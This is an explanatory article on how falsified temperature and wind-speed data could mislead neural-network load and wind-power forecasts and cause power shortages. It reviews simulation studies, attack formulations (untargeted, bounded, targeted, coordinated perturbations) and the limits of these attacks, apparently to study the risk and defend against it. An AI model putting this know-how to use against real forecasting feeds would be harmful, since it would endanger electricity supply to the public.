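# Falsified weather data and the power grid: how misled forecasts could cause shortages, and what limits the damage

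## How weather data becomes a power schedule

Falsified weather data could disrupt an electricity supply without anyone touching the grid's equipment. Power companies decide a day ahead which plants to run, partly from temperature forecasts. If someone altered those forecasts to make a freezing day look mild, the companies would underestimate demand and schedule too few plants. When the cold arrived, the grid operator would have hours or minutes to find more power, and would have to cut off some customers if it couldn't.

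Engineers have worked for decades to make demand forecasts more accurate. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) wrote that theirs was, to their knowledge, the first study of how secure those forecasts are. They concentrated on temperature because demand depends heavily on it and power companies mostly get temperature data from outside services.

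The phrase "smart energy system", often used in discussions of the threat, covers both grid control rooms, where forecasting software advises human operators, and the automated management of buildings, batteries and small generators. For example, a controller may warm an office before a cold morning, or a home battery may charge overnight because the forecast shows little sun. Small installations have multiplied in France, where customers who use their own solar power had almost 850,000 at the end of 2025, up from nearly 40,000 seven years earlier, according to RTE's *Consumption remained stable in 2025 at a lower level than pre-crisis*, part of an annual review by the company that runs the country's high-voltage grid. Together they amount to 5.4 gigawatts (GW), or 18% of French solar capacity; a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of one nuclear reactor. Control room operators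 may notice that a forecast looks odd, whereas a battery controller usually works unattended. However, a single battery moves so little power that a great many would have to act on the same wrong forecast to noticeably affect a national grid.

### Why supply has to match demand

A grid's wires do not store electricity, so supply has to match what customers use every second. Batteries and pumped-storage reservoirs can store some energy, but only a little compared with a country's consumption. According to RTE, pumping water into French reservoirs used 8.1 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2025, while the country consumed 446.1 TWh.

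An imbalance between supply and demand changes the grid's frequency. In Europe the voltage alternates 50 times a second (50 hertz), in step with the spinning generators in power plants. If customers draw more power than the plants produce, the difference comes from the generators' energy of motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls across the whole connected grid. If the plants produce too much, the frequency rises. Power plants tolerate only small deviations. Beyond certain limits, protective devices disconnect them, which makes a shortage worse. RTE therefore describes its job as guaranteeing the balance at every instant. ENISA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI* (2023), a study by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also treats this balance as the core challenge of any smart grid.

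Underestimating demand is riskier than overestimating it, because the plants that could have covered the difference may be shut down, and some need many hours to start. Overestimating demand mainly costs money, since owners start plants that aren't needed and then turn them down, export the surplus or switch them off again.

RTE's *Perspectives pour le système électrique pour l'hiver 2025-2026* (2025) identifies hours of abundant generation and low demand as the most challenging to operate. Few plants are left to turn down, wind and solar farms stop and restart when prices go negative, and voltage becomes harder to control. Inflating the demand forecast for a sunny spring Sunday would add to these problems, while on a cold winter evening the dangerous error is a demand forecast that is too low.

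### One winter day, from thermometer to power plant

The data for a Tuesday in January, for example, come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships, radars and satellites. Weather centres collect these readings around the clock.

Data assimilation is the step in which a centre merges these many observations into one picture of the atmosphere. The centre already has a forecast from a few hours earlier, and it corrects that forecast with the new readings, giving each a weight that depends on its reliability. For one temperature at one place, the rule in its simplest form is:

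corrected value = earlier forecast + K × (observation − earlier forecast)

K lies between 0 and 1. It equals the error variance of the earlier forecast (its average squared error) divided by the sum of the forecast's and the observation's error variances. If the earlier forecast was 0°C, a station reports 3°C and the two are equally reliable, K is one half and the corrected value is 1.5°C. If the station's typical error is twice the forecast's, K drops to one fifth and the corrected value to 0.6°C. Real systems correct millions of values together, so neighbouring stations also affect each result. The systems also discard readings implausibly far from the earlier forecast. As a result, a single false thermometer usually has a limited effect.

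A computer model uses this starting picture to calculate how the atmosphere will develop over the following days, and the centre repeats the calculation several times a day. The results reach the power company as a weather feed, the stream of observations or forecasts it receives from a weather service or vendor. Chen and colleagues consider the feed more exposed than the forecasting software, which is under the operators' own protection. The weather centre checks the data before it enters the feed, so the power company has to notice any later changes itself.

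On Monday morning the company's software turns the feed into a demand forecast: an estimate of how much electricity customers will use at each hour ahead. Engineers also call it a load forecast. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, lightly simplified, the model is a function f:

predicted demand at hour t + k = f(X at hours t − H to t)

Each X contains the recorded demand, the temperature, and markers for such things as the weekday, the hour and the type of weather. H sets how much history the model uses, and k is how far ahead it predicts, typically between an hour and a day. Engineers fit the function to past records, which contain actual temperatures, by minimizing the average absolute difference between predicted and actual demand. In daily use, future temperatures are not yet known, so the model uses forecast temperatures instead, and the function does not check whether they are sound.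 A company can also run the model forward hour by hour, treating each prediction as recorded demand, so an early error can carry over into later hours.

A common score for such models is the mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the forecast errors over many hours, as a percentage of the true values. A forecast of 76 GW for an hour in which customers use 80 GW is 5% off. The score does not show whether forecasts were too high or too low, and because it is an average, a model with an excellent score can still forecast far too little demand for seven o'clock on one cold evening.

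Wind and solar power need their own forecasts. ENISA's study describes a hypothetical electricity supplier with two machine-learning models, one to forecast the next day's renewable production and one to forecast the next day's consumption. The renewables model combines outside providers' forecasts of sunshine, cloud cover and wind speed with the technical characteristics of the panels and turbines and their past output. The study's outline of the consumption model lists calendar, population and past consumption data, but not temperature. In a country with much electric heating, a forecaster would be very unlikely to leave out temperature, so both models would use weather data.

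The remaining plants have to cover demand minus wind and solar output. Overestimating wind therefore has the same effect as underestimating demand, and the two errors can add up. If the company underestimates demand by 3 GW and overestimates wind by 2 GW, it will be 5 GW short. Wind power forecasts are also sensitive to errors in wind speed, because the power in the wind grows with the cube of its speed. Below a turbine's full output, a speed forecast 10% too high can mean a power forecast about a third too high.

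The next step is unit commitment, the decision, usually made a day ahead, about which power plants will run in each hour. In much of the United States, the grid operator makes this decision by computing the cheapest set of plants that can cover the forecast and a safety margin, given each plant's start-up time and minimum output. In most of Europe, the companies that own the plants decide, largely based on the results of an auction that closes around noon the day before, and the grid operator checks whether the total will be enough. ENISA's study gives all these roles to one supplier for simplicity. That supplier's staff see the forecasts on a dashboard and use them to adjust how much power they procure, so a person still makes the purchasing decision.

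This decision matters because plants differ in how quickly they can start. A hydroelectric plant can start within minutes and a simple gas turbine in perhaps half an hour, but a large steam plant that has gone cold needs many hours. If operators leave a steam plant off because of Monday's forecast, it may not be ready by Tuesday evening.

The schedule can still be corrected. As new weather forecasts arrive through Monday afternoon and night, companies buy, sell and reschedule power, a process known as intraday revision. By Tuesday morning the operator also has readings from its own meters, which show how much power customers are drawing and don't depend on the weather feed. If demand at breakfast is already several gigawatts above the forecast, the control room knows well before the evening peak that something is wrong, whatever the cause. A false forecast does damage mainly when the plants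 needed to correct the error can no longer start in time.

Dispatch is the decision, made close to real time, about how much each running plant produces. Operators also keep spare generating capacity, called the reserve, ready to cover forecast errors and plant failures. They set its size based on factors such as past errors and the largest single failure they expect to have to survive. Some of the reserve works automatically. When the frequency drops, controllers at power plants and batteries raise output within seconds and halt the fall. Over the next few minutes, a signal from the control room calls up slower reserve, which brings the frequency back to 50 hertz and frees the fast reserve for the next disturbance. This process, called frequency control, responds to the imbalance itself, so it works the same way whether a plant has failed or a forecast was wrong.

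If the operator sees that reserve will run short, it can try milder measures before cutting anyone off. RTE lists public appeals to use less power, an alert system called Ecowatt and a brief voltage reduction on local networks. The next step is load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers so that the rest of the grid stays up. When operators order it, they typically rotate the cuts between districts, an hour or two at a time. In an emergency, automatic relays also disconnect customers, starting in continental Europe when the frequency falls to 49 hertz.

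A blackout, unlike load shedding, is an uncontrolled collapse of supply over a wide area, in which plants and lines disconnect one after another faster than anyone can intervene. The difference matters for judging the scenario. Operators can see a shortage coming when it builds up over a cold afternoon, and if all else fails, it should end in load shedding. A blackout would require a further failure, too fast for either the operators or the automatic relays to contain.

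### What three degrees amount to in France

In France, for example, where many homes have electric heating, demand in cold weather rises by up to 2,400 MW for each degree the temperature falls, according to RTE's *Synthèse : L’équilibre offre-demande d’électricité pour l’hiver 2018-2019* (2018). A forecast that was three degrees too warm across the whole country could therefore understate demand by as much as 3 × 2,400 = 7,200 MW.

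SocialMag's *Électricité abondante, électrification lente* still quoted the figure in November 2026, and consumption data support it. The first quarter of 2025 was on average 1.2 degrees colder than the same quarter of 2024, and RTE attributes almost 6 TWh of additional consumption to the cold. That averages close to 2,800 MW over the quarter's 2,160 hours, or about 2,300 MW per degree.

An error of 7.2 GW is about 8% of the highest demand in 2025, which was 88 GW. RTE estimated that in the winter of 2025–26 France could call on 3.7 GW of voluntary demand reductions, 1.8 GW of coal plants and 1.4 GW of oil-fired turbines. These total 6.9 GW, slightly less than the error. France also had 12.2 GW of gas plants, as well as imports, but much of this would already be in the schedule on a cold evening.

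An unintentional forecast error somewhat less than half as large occurred on Monday, 5 January 2026. Révolution Énergétique's *Plus de 90 GW de puissance* reported that French demand was 3 GW above the previous day's forecast and 2 GW above the same-day forecast, which had already removed a third of the error. The next morning, demand reached 90.2 GW, its highest level since 2018. Gas plants were supplying 8 GW, oil-fired plants 1 GW, hydroelectric plants 15 GW and neighbouring countries almost 8 GW, and 49 of the 57 reactors were producing. The price of the slower automatic reserve jumped to €400 per megawatt-hour. The error was expensive, but the grid had the means to absorb it.

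A real three-degree error could amount to less than 7.2 GW, because 2,400 MW per degree is an upper figure and the temperature would have to be wrong everywhere. In the Paris region, the winter response is roughly 300 MW per degree, according to an analysis by the business school emlyon. A three-degree error only there would hide about 900 MW of demand, well under the error of 5 January, which involved no tampering. In summer the effect is weaker and reversed, since heat raises demand through air conditioning. Révolution Énergétique's *Malgré la canicule, le réseau électrique français ne sourcille pas selon RTE* gives 0.7 to 1 GW for each additional degree during the heatwave of June 2026. A three-degree error would then amount to 2.1 to 3 GW, and only a forecast that was too cool would leave the country short.

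The danger posed by the full 7.2 GW error, from a three-degree error in the forecast, depends on the year. RTE expected no shortage in the winter of 2025–26 unless several misfortunes coincided, such as an intense cold spell with little wind, a sharp fall in nuclear output or limits on imports. Boursorama's *Electricité* (2026) reported that RTE again saw no need for particular vigilance in 2026–27. According to SocialMag, available nuclear capacity in November 2026 was 50 GW, 10 GW more than in 2022, an increase larger than the whole 7.2 GW error. The same false forecast would have been much more serious in the winter of 2022–23, when many reactors were out of service and RTE was openly worried about supply.

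### Deliberate errors and honest ones

An adversarial input is data altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gives a wrong answer. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers found that faint, carefully chosen changes to a picture could make a well-trained program misidentify it. In demand forecasting, the altered data might be temperatures within a degree or two of the real ones. Chen and colleagues note that the forecaster adjusts the model to reduce its errors on fixed data, while the attacker adjusts the data to push a fixed model's prediction up or down. A limit on the size of the change represents the checks the attacker hopes to pass. One proposed remedy, adversarial training, is to train the model on deliberately altered inputs so that such changes mislead it less.

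Ordinary forecast errors can be as large as deliberate ones, and during a shortage operators see demand above forecast and too few plants running in either case. The same reserve covers both. Ordinary errors are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and errors in different regions partly cancel, though a badly predicted cold front can push many of them in one direction. An attacker would choose the direction and could try to keep it the same across a whole country. Reserves that operators have sized using past ordinary errors may be too small to cover that.

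Training-data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from, rather than the data it reads when in use. Falsified temperatures in tomorrow's weather feed are an adversarial input, and they do no further harm once someone corrects the feed. But if engineers train the model on an archive that contains falsified temperatures, the model itself will be wrong, and it will keep making bad forecasts from accurate weather data until someone retrains it.

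Attackers who break into grid controls can cut power without misleading a forecast. In December 2015, attackers broke into the systems of Ukrainian distribution companies and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting power to some 225,000 customers. Researchers have also studied at length a less direct attack, in which false readings from the grid's own meters give operators a wrong picture of its present state. Chen and colleagues observe that most of this earlier work assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the grid and considerable power to tamper with its equipment. An attacker using false weather data would need neither, but the data would work only through later decisions by other people and programs, and each decision is a chance to catch it.

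Studies of such attacks also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's inner workings, including the numerical values it acquired in training. Chen and colleagues call this a strong assumption and use it as a benchmark for the other attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know those workings and has to infer the model's behaviour from similar historical data or from its outputs for trial inputs. Chen and colleagues still assume that their black-box attacker knows the general type of model in use. Both labels refer only to knowledge of the forecasting model, so someone who knows the model perfectly may still not know how much spare capacity the grid will have on a given evening.

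## False temperatures and Swiss electricity demand: the 2019 simulations

Chen and colleagues, three engineers at the University of Washington, presented their simulations in June 2019 at an energy conference in Phoenix, Arizona. They trained forecasting models on real Swiss electricity demand, altered the input temperatures by a few degrees, and had a simulated grid operator schedule its power plants using the resulting forecasts. The simulated operator had to cut off customers on about three days in ten.

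The study had two close precedents. Chen, Tan and Deka (2018), in *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, had already misled a demand forecast for one simulated office building in Seattle. They changed the building's temperature settings by less than 2% on average and its occupancy figures by about 12%, and the forecast's mean absolute percentage error rose from 5.3% to 55%. Much smaller changes still raised it to 26%. An attacker would have needed access to data from inside the building to make such changes. Also in 2018, Luo, Hong and Fang compared how well demand forecasting models withstand attacks on their data. The 2019 study was new in combining an outside weather feed, the demand of a whole country and a simulation of the power plants that had to meet it.

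### Three forecasters and a limit on tampering

The demand data covered every hour from 1 January 2015 to 16 May 2017, or 867 days. Swiss demand then generally lay between 6,500 and 9,500 MW, roughly a tenth of the French winter peak. Chen and colleagues combined the demand data with archived day-ahead weather forecasts for Zurich, Basel, Lucerne and other large cities, and with markers for the hour, weekday and season. They trained the forecasters on 80% of the data and kept the rest, about 173 days, for testing.

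All three forecasters were neural networks, programs that learn a relationship from examples by adjusting many internal weights. A feed-forward network processes all the past hours at once, while a recurrent network processes them one after another and keeps a running summary. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with extra components that control how much of the earlier hours the summary retains. With unaltered temperatures, the three networks' forecasts were off by 1.5% to 1.7% on average, about as accurate as other published forecasters of the time.

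The simulated attacker could change only the temperatures, each by no more than a fixed limit, which was 4°F (2.2°C) in most tests. Chen and colleagues tested two black-box attacks. In the substitute-model attack, the attacker trains a separate forecaster on historical data and finds false temperatures that mislead it, hoping they will also mislead the real one. In the trial-input attack, the attacker uses the real forecaster's responses to various temperatures to choose the false ones.

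| Forecaster | Average error, unaltered temperatures | Substitute-model attack, up to 4°F | Trial-input attack, up to 4°F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

Forecast errors grew six- to eightfold. The LSTM was the most accurate forecaster on clean data, but under the trial-input attack it did slightly worse than the plain recurrent network. Trial inputs worked better than a substitute model in every case because they measure how the real forecaster responds. Either calculation took less than a second on a laptop, so computing power would not limit an attacker. It would be much harder to get into the weather feed and to obtain either good historical data or the use of the company's forecaster.

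When attackers could change temperatures by at most 1°F (0.6°C), the recurrent network's forecast moved by more than 500 MW in some hours. With a limit of 5°F (2.8°C), it moved by more than 1,200 MW. Attacks that lowered the forecast generally caused larger errors than attacks that raised it.

### Why coordinated errors add up

A shift of 500 MW for 1°F corresponds to 900 MW per degree Celsius, or roughly a tenth of Swiss demand. The French figure of 2,400 MW per degree is less than 3% of the country's winter peak. Weather half a degree milder would hardly change Swiss consumption by several hundred megawatts, so the shift in the forecast was far larger than any real effect of temperature. This suggests that the false data did something other than make the whole country look slightly warmer.

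A forecaster of this kind takes in temperatures for several cities and many hours, each of which has a small influence on the demand forecast. After training, a higher temperature in one city at noon may lower the forecast a little, while a higher temperature in another city the evening before may raise it a little. Ordinary errors in the temperature forecasts are unrelated to these influences, so most of their effects cancel out. An attacker who knows or can estimate the influences can raise some temperatures and lower others so that every change pushes the demand forecast in the same direction.

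For small changes, the effect on the forecast is approximately a sum:

change in forecast ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ

Here each d is the error in one temperature and each s is the forecaster's sensitivity to it, in megawatts per degree. Suppose 100 temperatures are each wrong by 1°F, and each has a sensitivity of 5 MW per degree Fahrenheit, positive or negative. If the signs of the errors are random, the typical total grows with the square root of the number of temperatures and is 5 × √100 = 50 MW. If someone chooses the signs so that all the effects add up, the total is 5 × 100 = 500 MW, even though each temperature is still wrong by only 1°F.

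Real weather errors are not independent, but even an error that is the same everywhere raises the forecast through some inputs and lowers it through others, so it usually shifts the forecast less than a tailored error does. Adding up the effects of the individual inputs is also accurate only for small changes, because a neural network's sensitivity to each input varies as the inputs change. That may be why a fivefold increase in the limit on temperature changes only slightly more than doubled the shift in the forecast.

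The clean results give some indirect support for this explanation. The archived forecasts presumably contained the usual day-ahead errors of a degree or so, and the networks still came within 1.7% of actual demand. A test with random errors of up to 4°F would have shown directly how much of the damage came from coordination, but Chen and colleagues did not run one.

### From a wrong forecast to a power cut

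To find out how the errors would affect a grid, Chen and colleagues simulated a simple one with seven power plants and a total capacity of 11,900 MW. They used Swiss demand data but took the plants' costs, minimum running times and rates of changing output from a textbook. One program used the day-ahead forecast to decide which plants to run (unit commitment), with a reserve of 3%. A second set the running plants' output to meet actual demand (dispatch). If those plants could not meet it, the simulation recorded load shedding.

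For a demand of 9,000 MW, a 3% reserve is 270 MW. False temperatures within the 4°F limit could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 MW, nearly four times as much. The operator also calculates the reserve from the false forecast. If the forecast is 8,000 MW, the reserve is 240 MW and the plants need a combined capacity of only 8,240 MW, which is 760 MW less than the 9,000 MW customers will want.

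Underestimating demand does not always cause a shortage, because each plant adds a large amount of capacity. The seven plants averaged 1,700 MW each. To reach 8,240 MW, the program might have to start a plant that brought the total to 9,300 MW, and the surplus could cover the error. On another day, the same error might be just large enough to make the last plant seem unnecessary. In one case Chen and colleagues describe, the false forecast led the program to leave a 1,500 MW plant off, and around midday demand exceeded the capacity of the plants that were running.

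The 2019 simulations tested the attacks on ten weeks of data, with temperatures changed by up to 4°F. Load shedding occurred on 19 of the 70 days (27%) with the substitute-model attack and on 22 days (31%) with the trial-input attack. Much more often, on 63 and 60 days respectively, the running plants could not adjust their output as fast as demand changed. In one example, consumption rose steeply at five and six in the morning, but the false forecast had shown a flatter rise, so the program had not scheduled enough plants able to keep up.

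These counts of days don't show how much power customers lost or for how long. A cut of 20 MW for an hour counts the same as a cut of 700 MW for a whole evening. The 70 days are also better treated as separate trials than as one long campaign, because if demand exceeded the forecast by 1,000 MW several days in a row, the company's staff would start looking for the cause well before the 70 days were over.

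Raising the forecast was less dangerous but still expensive. In a test on three weeks of data, small temperature changes mostly added start-up costs for plants that weren't needed. Larger changes sometimes led to a completely different schedule, and on some days the extra cost equalled that of four to five hours of normal operation, at about $72,000 an hour.

### The follow-up on two test networks

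The seven-plant grid had no power lines, so any plant could supply any customer. The same group, joined by Ling Zhang, added lines in a second study, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019). It used two standard test networks, one with 14 connection points and one with 118. Each point with customers had its own demand forecast, and the attacker could falsify the temperatures used in only some of these forecasts. The limits on the temperature changes ranged up to 5°F.

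The simulations of the smaller network covered 122 test days. With accurate forecasts there was no load shedding, but under attack it occurred on from over 40 to over 100 of those days, depending on the size of the temperature changes, the number of forecasts affected and whether the attacker knew the network's layout. For the larger network, the study describes a single day, on which false forecasts at a small share of the points overloaded lines and left some customers without power.

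The finding that no load shedding occurred with accurate forecasts is important because the seven-plant study gives no load-shedding rate for undisturbed days. That makes it difficult to tell how many of its 19 or 22 days of load shedding were due to the attack and how many to a tight schedule. The test networks also had more spare capacity, with a total of over 1.5 times the year's highest demand, compared with about 1.25 times in the seven-plant grid. Customers still lost power when forecasts were falsified, because the extra plants couldn't help if the operator had left them off at the start of the day.

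### What the simulated grids left out

The most important omission is that the schedule could not be corrected during the day. The simulated operator chose its plants the day before and had to manage with them, and nobody compared the forecast with meter readings. Switzerland is well placed to make such corrections, because hydropower supplies more than half of its electricity and much of that comes from reservoirs.

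The grids also had no imports. Switzerland has strong connections to France, Germany, Austria and Italy, which can usually provide several hundred megawatts at short notice. Imports helped France through the cold days of January 2026.

The 3% reserve is questionable because one of the simulation's seven plants had a capacity of 1,500 MW, which 270 MW of reserve could not have replaced. Operators commonly plan for the failure of their largest plant, and one that did so here would have held or shared more than five times as much reserve. That would have covered a forecast error of 1,000 MW, provided that no large plant failed on the same day.

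Other assumptions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. In the substitute-model attack, the attacker's forecaster was trained on the same data as the real one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller or different dataset could weaken the attack, but they did not measure by how much. The trial-input attack needed no such data, but the attacker had to query the company's forecaster repeatedly. Chen and colleagues consider this plausible where a company buys its forecasts as an online service. A forecaster that runs only inside a control room would be much harder to query.

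They also did not test whether anyone would notice the false temperatures. They relied on the limit and on the similarity between the altered temperature curves and the originals. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), a review of this field, points out that power systems have checks besides human inspection, so attack methods developed for images need modification. A company could, for example, compare its feed with a second weather service's. A difference of 2°C in one city would mean little, but an odd pattern of differences across many cities and hours might stand out.

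Some omissions instead make the simulations understate the risk of shortages. The seven-plant model left out power lines, so one region could never run short while another had a surplus. All its plants were always available, whereas on a real winter day several may be out for repairs. The attacker falsified only temperatures, although false wind or sunshine forecasts could add to the shortfall. Imports might also be scarce when they were most needed, since neighbouring countries often have the same cold weather and might be using the same falsified feed. The attacker in the seven-plant study also knew nothing about the grid and did not wait for a day when supply was tight.

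The load-shedding rates are probably much too high for a country like Switzerland on an ordinary day. Intraday correction, imports and a realistic reserve would each remove a large part of a 1,000 MW error, and the simulated grid of seven textbook plants had none of them. The forecasting result is more solid because it doesn't depend on the simulated plants. Well-chosen temperature errors of a few degrees made three otherwise accurate forecasters wrong by around a tenth.

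### Extensions and criticisms since 2025

Researchers have since extended the Swiss experiment, though mostly with public datasets and test networks rather than an operator's own forecaster and plants. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) studied how many weather values an attacker would have to change. They trained an LSTM and a related network on hourly demand from American homes and commercial buildings, giving each forecaster the previous 72 hours of data. Changing ten weather values chosen for their influence on the forecast increased the LSTM's error, on average, 2.4 times as much as a standard attack that did not select values this way. For the other network, the average was 3.4 times as much. Going from ten values to a hundred increased the error further, but with diminishing returns.

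The sensitivities in the sum above are therefore very unequal, at least in these forecasters, so an attacker might not need to control the whole feed. Commercial buildings were affected more than homes, possibly because their demand depends more on the weather. The study was mainly about restarting a local network after a blackout. During the restart, one of the network's four sections came back normally despite the false forecasts.

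Newer forecasting models include time-series foundation models, which learn from large collections of data from many fields and can then forecast a new series, such as a region's electricity demand, without further training. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of these models on eight datasets, including one of electricity consumption. On the electricity data, a white-box attack increased TimesFM's error by about 27 times its normal level, averaged over several attack strengths, but increased the errors of UniTS and TimeMoE by only about a fifth. In a black-box attack, TimesFM's error rose by 145% and TabPFN-TS's by 53%, while UniTS's did not change measurably.

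These figures can't be compared directly with the Swiss ones. Zhang and colleagues altered past values of the series being forecast, which a power company gets from its own meters, rather than weather data. They also allowed fairly large changes to between a quarter and all of the values. Still, their results suggest that accurate forecasting models differ in vulnerability more than the 2019 simulations implied. The three Swiss networks were closely related and ended up with similar errors, but across a wider range of designs, the choice of model can determine whether a forecast is useless or nearly normal.

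They also found that a longer history, which usually improves a forecast, can make an attack more effective. When they gave the models 512 past values instead of 128, the error under one white-box attack increased more than sevenfold. This is consistent with how coordinated errors add up, since more inputs give the attacker more small effects to combine.

A large forecast error does not necessarily cause a lot of damage. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), a different group at Xi'an Jiaotong University, studied training-data poisoning on local power networks in *Mind the Intention*. Their attack caused larger operating losses than an earlier method, even though it distorted the forecast less. An average error of 9% or 13% is therefore a poor measure of danger on its own. The same average can be harmless if the errors fall in hours with plenty of spare capacity, and serious if they fall at the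 evening peak.

False forecasts can also affect what customers do. Some factories schedule their most power-hungry work for when they expect electricity to be cheap, a practice called demand response. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) reports simulated attacks on the price forecasts behind such plans, in which altered inputs significantly changed the predicted prices. Factories that acted on those prices would change actual demand, whereas the false data in the Swiss simulations changed only the forecast.

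The most serious criticism of this line of work concerns timing. Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil, who study forecasts of mobile-network traffic, list three constraints on anyone who tampers with a live forecast. The attacker can't change the past, doesn't know future values, and has to work with successive inputs that overlap. All three constraints apply to a weather feed. Forecasts made at noon and an hour later use almost the same temperatures. If the company has already stored 6°C for Zurich at nine o'clock, an attacker can't make it 5°C for the noon forecast and 7°C for the next one. Yet the formula that Chen and colleagues used in the Swiss study treats each forecast as a separate problem in which the attacker can change every temperature in the window.

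Researchers have begun to build these constraints into their attacks. Miermont and colleagues propose an attack that respects all three, and *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) covers alterations that stay consistent over time. An attacker must also gain access to the data. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) criticises earlier attacks on renewable-energy forecasts for assuming direct access to the forecasts or to past production data, and the Swiss simulations likewise assume the attacker already controls the feed.

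*Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, a review of how realistic such attacks are, adds that falsified live readings must obey the physics of the system they describe to escape detection. Falsified temperatures would have to differ believably between neighbouring cities and rise and fall believably over the day, which would rule out many of the combinations that mislead a forecaster most. The review includes only one study of this type of attack, so there is little evidence on how much of the 9% to 13% error would remain under those conditions.

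## False wind data and German wind power forecasts

The Swiss simulations distorted the demand forecast, but overestimating the wind can leave a grid just as short of power. SMARD, the German energy regulator's data platform, publishes the country's residual load, which is demand minus wind and solar output, for every quarter-hour. The residual load falls to zero or below when wind and solar power meet or exceed the country's demand. At 6 p.m., the grid operators submit their wind and solar forecasts for the next day, and SMARD also publishes a forecast of the residual load.

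Germany had 68.1 GW of onshore wind capacity at the end of 2025, according to Energy-Charts, a German electricity data service. A forecast error equal to 10% of that capacity would be 6.8 GW, close to the 7.2 GW by which a three-degree temperature error could make a forecast understate French demand.

Overestimating the wind is much worse than underestimating it. In *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment* (2025), a simulated operator schedules plants to meet the residual load on a test grid. Each megawatt-hour of wasted wind power costs the operator $50, and each megawatt-hour that customers go without costs $25,000.

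### One model for wind farms and one for all of Germany

Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Energy Economics and Energy System Technology and the University of Kassel tested how far small changes in wind speed data could mislead two forecasting models (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, 2023). Both models predict wind power for each of the next eight hours.

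The wind-farm model is an LSTM, like one of the Swiss forecasting models. Its inputs are a farm's output over the past 12 hours and the forecast wind speed at the site for the next eight hours. Heinrich and colleagues trained a separate copy for each of ten Australian wind farms.

The national model is a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images, and it processes weather maps much like pictures. Each map divides Germany and its surroundings into 8,500 squares, 10 km on a side, and gives the forecast wind speed about 100 metres above the ground in each. The model predicts the country's onshore wind output in a given hour from the map for that hour and the four before it, or 42,500 wind speeds. The maps came from the German weather service and the output data from the European grid operators' association. Both cover January 2019 to June 2021.

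The simulated attacker could change each wind speed by up to about 0.5 metres per second (m/s) but could not change the past output data. Heinrich and colleagues chose the 0.5 m/s limit using the power curve of a common German turbine. A real change of that size should never alter the turbine's output by more than 10% of its maximum. If a forecast moves much further than that, the model is responding to something other than wind strength.

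They measured accuracy by the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. The table shows this error as a percentage of installed capacity.

| Model and training | Unaltered data | Random changes | Calculated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farms, ordinary training | 12.90% | 13.01% | 15.30% |
| Wind farms, adversarial training | 13.24% | 13.29% | 14.99% |
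| Germany, ordinary training | 5.24% | 5.22% | 46.18% |
| Germany, adversarial training | 6.22% | 6.21% | 7.77% |

The national model was more accurate on unaltered data, as expected, because errors at different wind farms partly cancel. Calculated changes to the data multiplied its error almost ninefold. At Germany's 2025 onshore wind capacity, the error would rise from about 3.6 GW to 31 GW.

For each forecast, Heinrich and colleagues tried 100 random changes of the same maximum size and kept the most harmful, but even these had practically no effect. This comparison, which the Swiss study lacked, shows that almost all the damage to the national forecast came from coordinating the changes rather than from their size.

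### Spoiling, bounding and steering a forecast

An attacker may simply want the forecast to be as wrong as possible. Heinrich and colleagues call this an untargeted attack. If x is the true input data, δ the change, f the model and y the actual wind power, the attacker looks for the allowed δ that makes the error largest:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y)

Here L measures the distance between two series of hourly values. An attacker who does this cannot control the resulting forecast, which may be so strange that the control room rejects it.

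In a semi-targeted attack, the attacker also wants a large error but keeps the forecast within a chosen band so that it looks believable. Heinrich and colleagues tested four bands, each covering a quarter of the range from zero to full output. The band from 75% to 100% is the most dangerous on a calm day, because operators would expect wind power that the turbines won't produce.

A targeted attack steers the forecast towards a particular pattern, such as a steady rise over the next eight hours. The attacker then makes the distance to that pattern as small as possible:

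minimize L(f(x + δ), chosen pattern)

Heinrich and colleagues tested how freely an attacker could shape the forecast by trying to make it show rising, falling or constant output, or a zigzag that no real weather would produce. They consider targeted attacks the greatest threat because these could let an attacker profit on the electricity market or disrupt the grid at a chosen hour.

Simulations with German market data in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* support this view. False wind, solar and demand forecasts distorted the price forecasts that factories used to schedule production. An attack that pushed each day's price curve towards its mirror image, so that expensive hours looked cheap, cost the factories more than one that only maximized the forecast error. When the changes were small enough to escape notice, the factories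 still kept more than 90% of their savings from shifting production to cheaper hours.

### A robustness score from 0 to 1

A targeted attack can fail to produce the chosen pattern and still ruin the forecast, so Heinrich and colleagues score each model on both counts. The performance score compares the error under attack with the ordinary error:

performance score = exp(1 − error under attack / ordinary error)

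If the error stays the same, the score is 1. If it doubles, the score is exp(−1), or 0.37, and if it triples, 0.14. The deformation score measures how much closer the attack brought the forecast to the chosen pattern:

deformation score = exp(1 − distance before attack / distance after attack)

A forecast that moves halfway to the pattern scores 0.37. For bounded attacks, the distance is how far the forecast lies outside the band. Both scores have a maximum of 1. The total score is their harmonic mean:

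total = 2 × performance × deformation / (performance + deformation)

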